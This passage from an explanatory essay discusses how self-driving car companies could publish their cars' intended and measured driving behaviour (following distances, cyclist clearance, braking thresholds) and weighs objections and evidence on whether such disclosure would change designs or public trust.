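| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Requires disclosure after crashes | NHTSA, which publishes much of it | Amended in 2025 |
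| Chinese driver-assistance standard | Sets driving tests | Regulators | Published as a draft in 2025 |

Of these texts, only Regulation No. 157 sets one of the numbers that determine how safety and time are divided among road users, and it applies on roads without pedestrians or cyclists.

### What a company could publish

Readers would learn little if a company published its planner's weights. Doubling every weight in a cost function leaves the car's choices unchanged, and the effect of any one weight depends on all the others. Headways and braking thresholds are more useful to disclose because they have units and can be understood on their own.

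A behaviour specification describes what the car should do in a given situation, such as staying behind a cyclist unless it can leave 1.5 metres when passing. Tesla's recall report for its rolling-stop feature was close to such a specification, but Tesla filed it only when withdrawing the feature. If Tesla had filed a similar document before release, other people could have objected earlier.

A safety case explains how the company tested the car and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, but it can leave out how that risk is divided among road users. A car might cut total injuries by half while passing cyclists closer than human drivers do, and a safety case based on the total would not show this.

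Measured behaviour shows whether the car does what the company intended. A useful page would put the two side by side, as in this example for an imaginary car, with invented figures:

| Situation | What the car should do | What it did in the last three months | Can the passenger change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following at 108 km/h on a dry road | Stay at least 53 metres back (1.8 seconds) | Was closer for 2% of the time, mostly after other cars cut in | Only to a longer gap |
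| Passing a cyclist at up to 50 km/h | Leave at least 1.5 metres, or wait | Passed closer 6 times in 10,000 | No |
| Detecting a possible person in the road | Brake if the chance is above 1% | Made 3 needless hard stops per 10,000 km | No |
| Driving near the speed limit | Exceed it only to avoid a collision | Exceeded it for 0.4% of the time, mostly after missing a sign | Only to a lower speed |
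| Approaching a crosswalk where someone is waiting | Slow to 20 km/h | Did so in 97% of cases | No |

Below the table, the company would give the software version and the main assumptions, for example that the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s². It would explain that a 1% braking threshold implies that hitting a person is 99 times as bad as a needless stop. It would also give the reason for each recent change, such as increasing the clearance for cyclists from 1.3 to 1.5 metres.

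An outside tester could check the car's following distance in an afternoon by driving in front of it. The close passes would be much harder to test this way, since 3,000 passes would typically include only about two. To check them, an auditor would need access to the fleet's records.

### Objections to disclosure

Companies may object that such a page reveals trade secrets. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021) draws on interviews with about 50 developers, academics and others in the field. It reports that the detailed maps most developers use are normally proprietary, and that companies consider their differences in approach an important competitive advantage. This is a good reason to keep maps, code and training data confidential, but a weak one for hiding a following distance, because a competitor can measure it on any public road.

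One interviewee explained that the car sends recordings to the company, which does all the learning centrally. An update can therefore change the driving of a whole fleet at once, and a disclosure page written for last month's software may already be wrong. The company would have to repeat the measurements after each major update, which costs money, but it should do this anyway for its own safety checks.

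Other road users might also exploit published figures. A driver who knows how small a gap the car will tolerate, for example, could force a way in. People can learn much of this by watching the cars, but an exact figure would make it easier. A regulator could keep the figures that people might exploit confidential and publish the rest. A cyclist who knows that the car should leave 1.5 metres of clearance cannot exploit that figure, but can use it to report a car that left only one metre.

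Many people would also struggle to interpret the numbers. The Department for Transport commissioned six workshops in three places to ask the public about its proposed standard. Participants often found "careful and competent" ambiguous, and they tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than statistics or outcomes. The page should therefore begin with what the car does and then give the figures. "About twelve car lengths on a dry motorway" means more to most people than "1.8 seconds", and "waits behind a cyclist if there is not enough room" needs no number.

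Some trained networks have no headway or clearance setting to publish. Their developers can still state what they want the car to do, report what it does, and list any fixed rules that override the network. If they never gave the network a target clearance for passing cyclists, they would have to leave that entry in the second column blank, and readers would learn that nobody had chosen one.

### Whether disclosure changes anything

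Direct evidence is lacking on whether publishing such values changes how designers set them. Crash tests offer a partial comparison. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States began publishing ratings for crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Carmakers redesigned their vehicles to score well. In 2016, the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. Publishing the ratings had improved protection on the driver's side, but not reliably on the passenger's side. A page that reported clearance for cyclists but not for pedestrians could likewise improve clearance for cyclists without reliably improving it for pedestrians.

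The evidence on trust concerns safety and how companies talk about it, not published settings. People in the British workshops accepted the proposed standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than the standard of average driving. A DG Cities survey cited by the Department for Transport found that requiring cars to be safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support. Messages about the cars' safety features also worked better than messages about human error. These results suggest people want a high standard and a clear explanation of it, but neither study tested whether a table of driving behaviour would help them judge a car.

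More evidence may come from a study announced in King's College London's *School for Government awarded grant to study public trust in automated vehicles* (2026). Researchers who test disclosure should show people accurate pages for both cars that drive well and cars that drive badly, because a page showing that a car often passes cyclists too closely ought to reduce people's trust in it.
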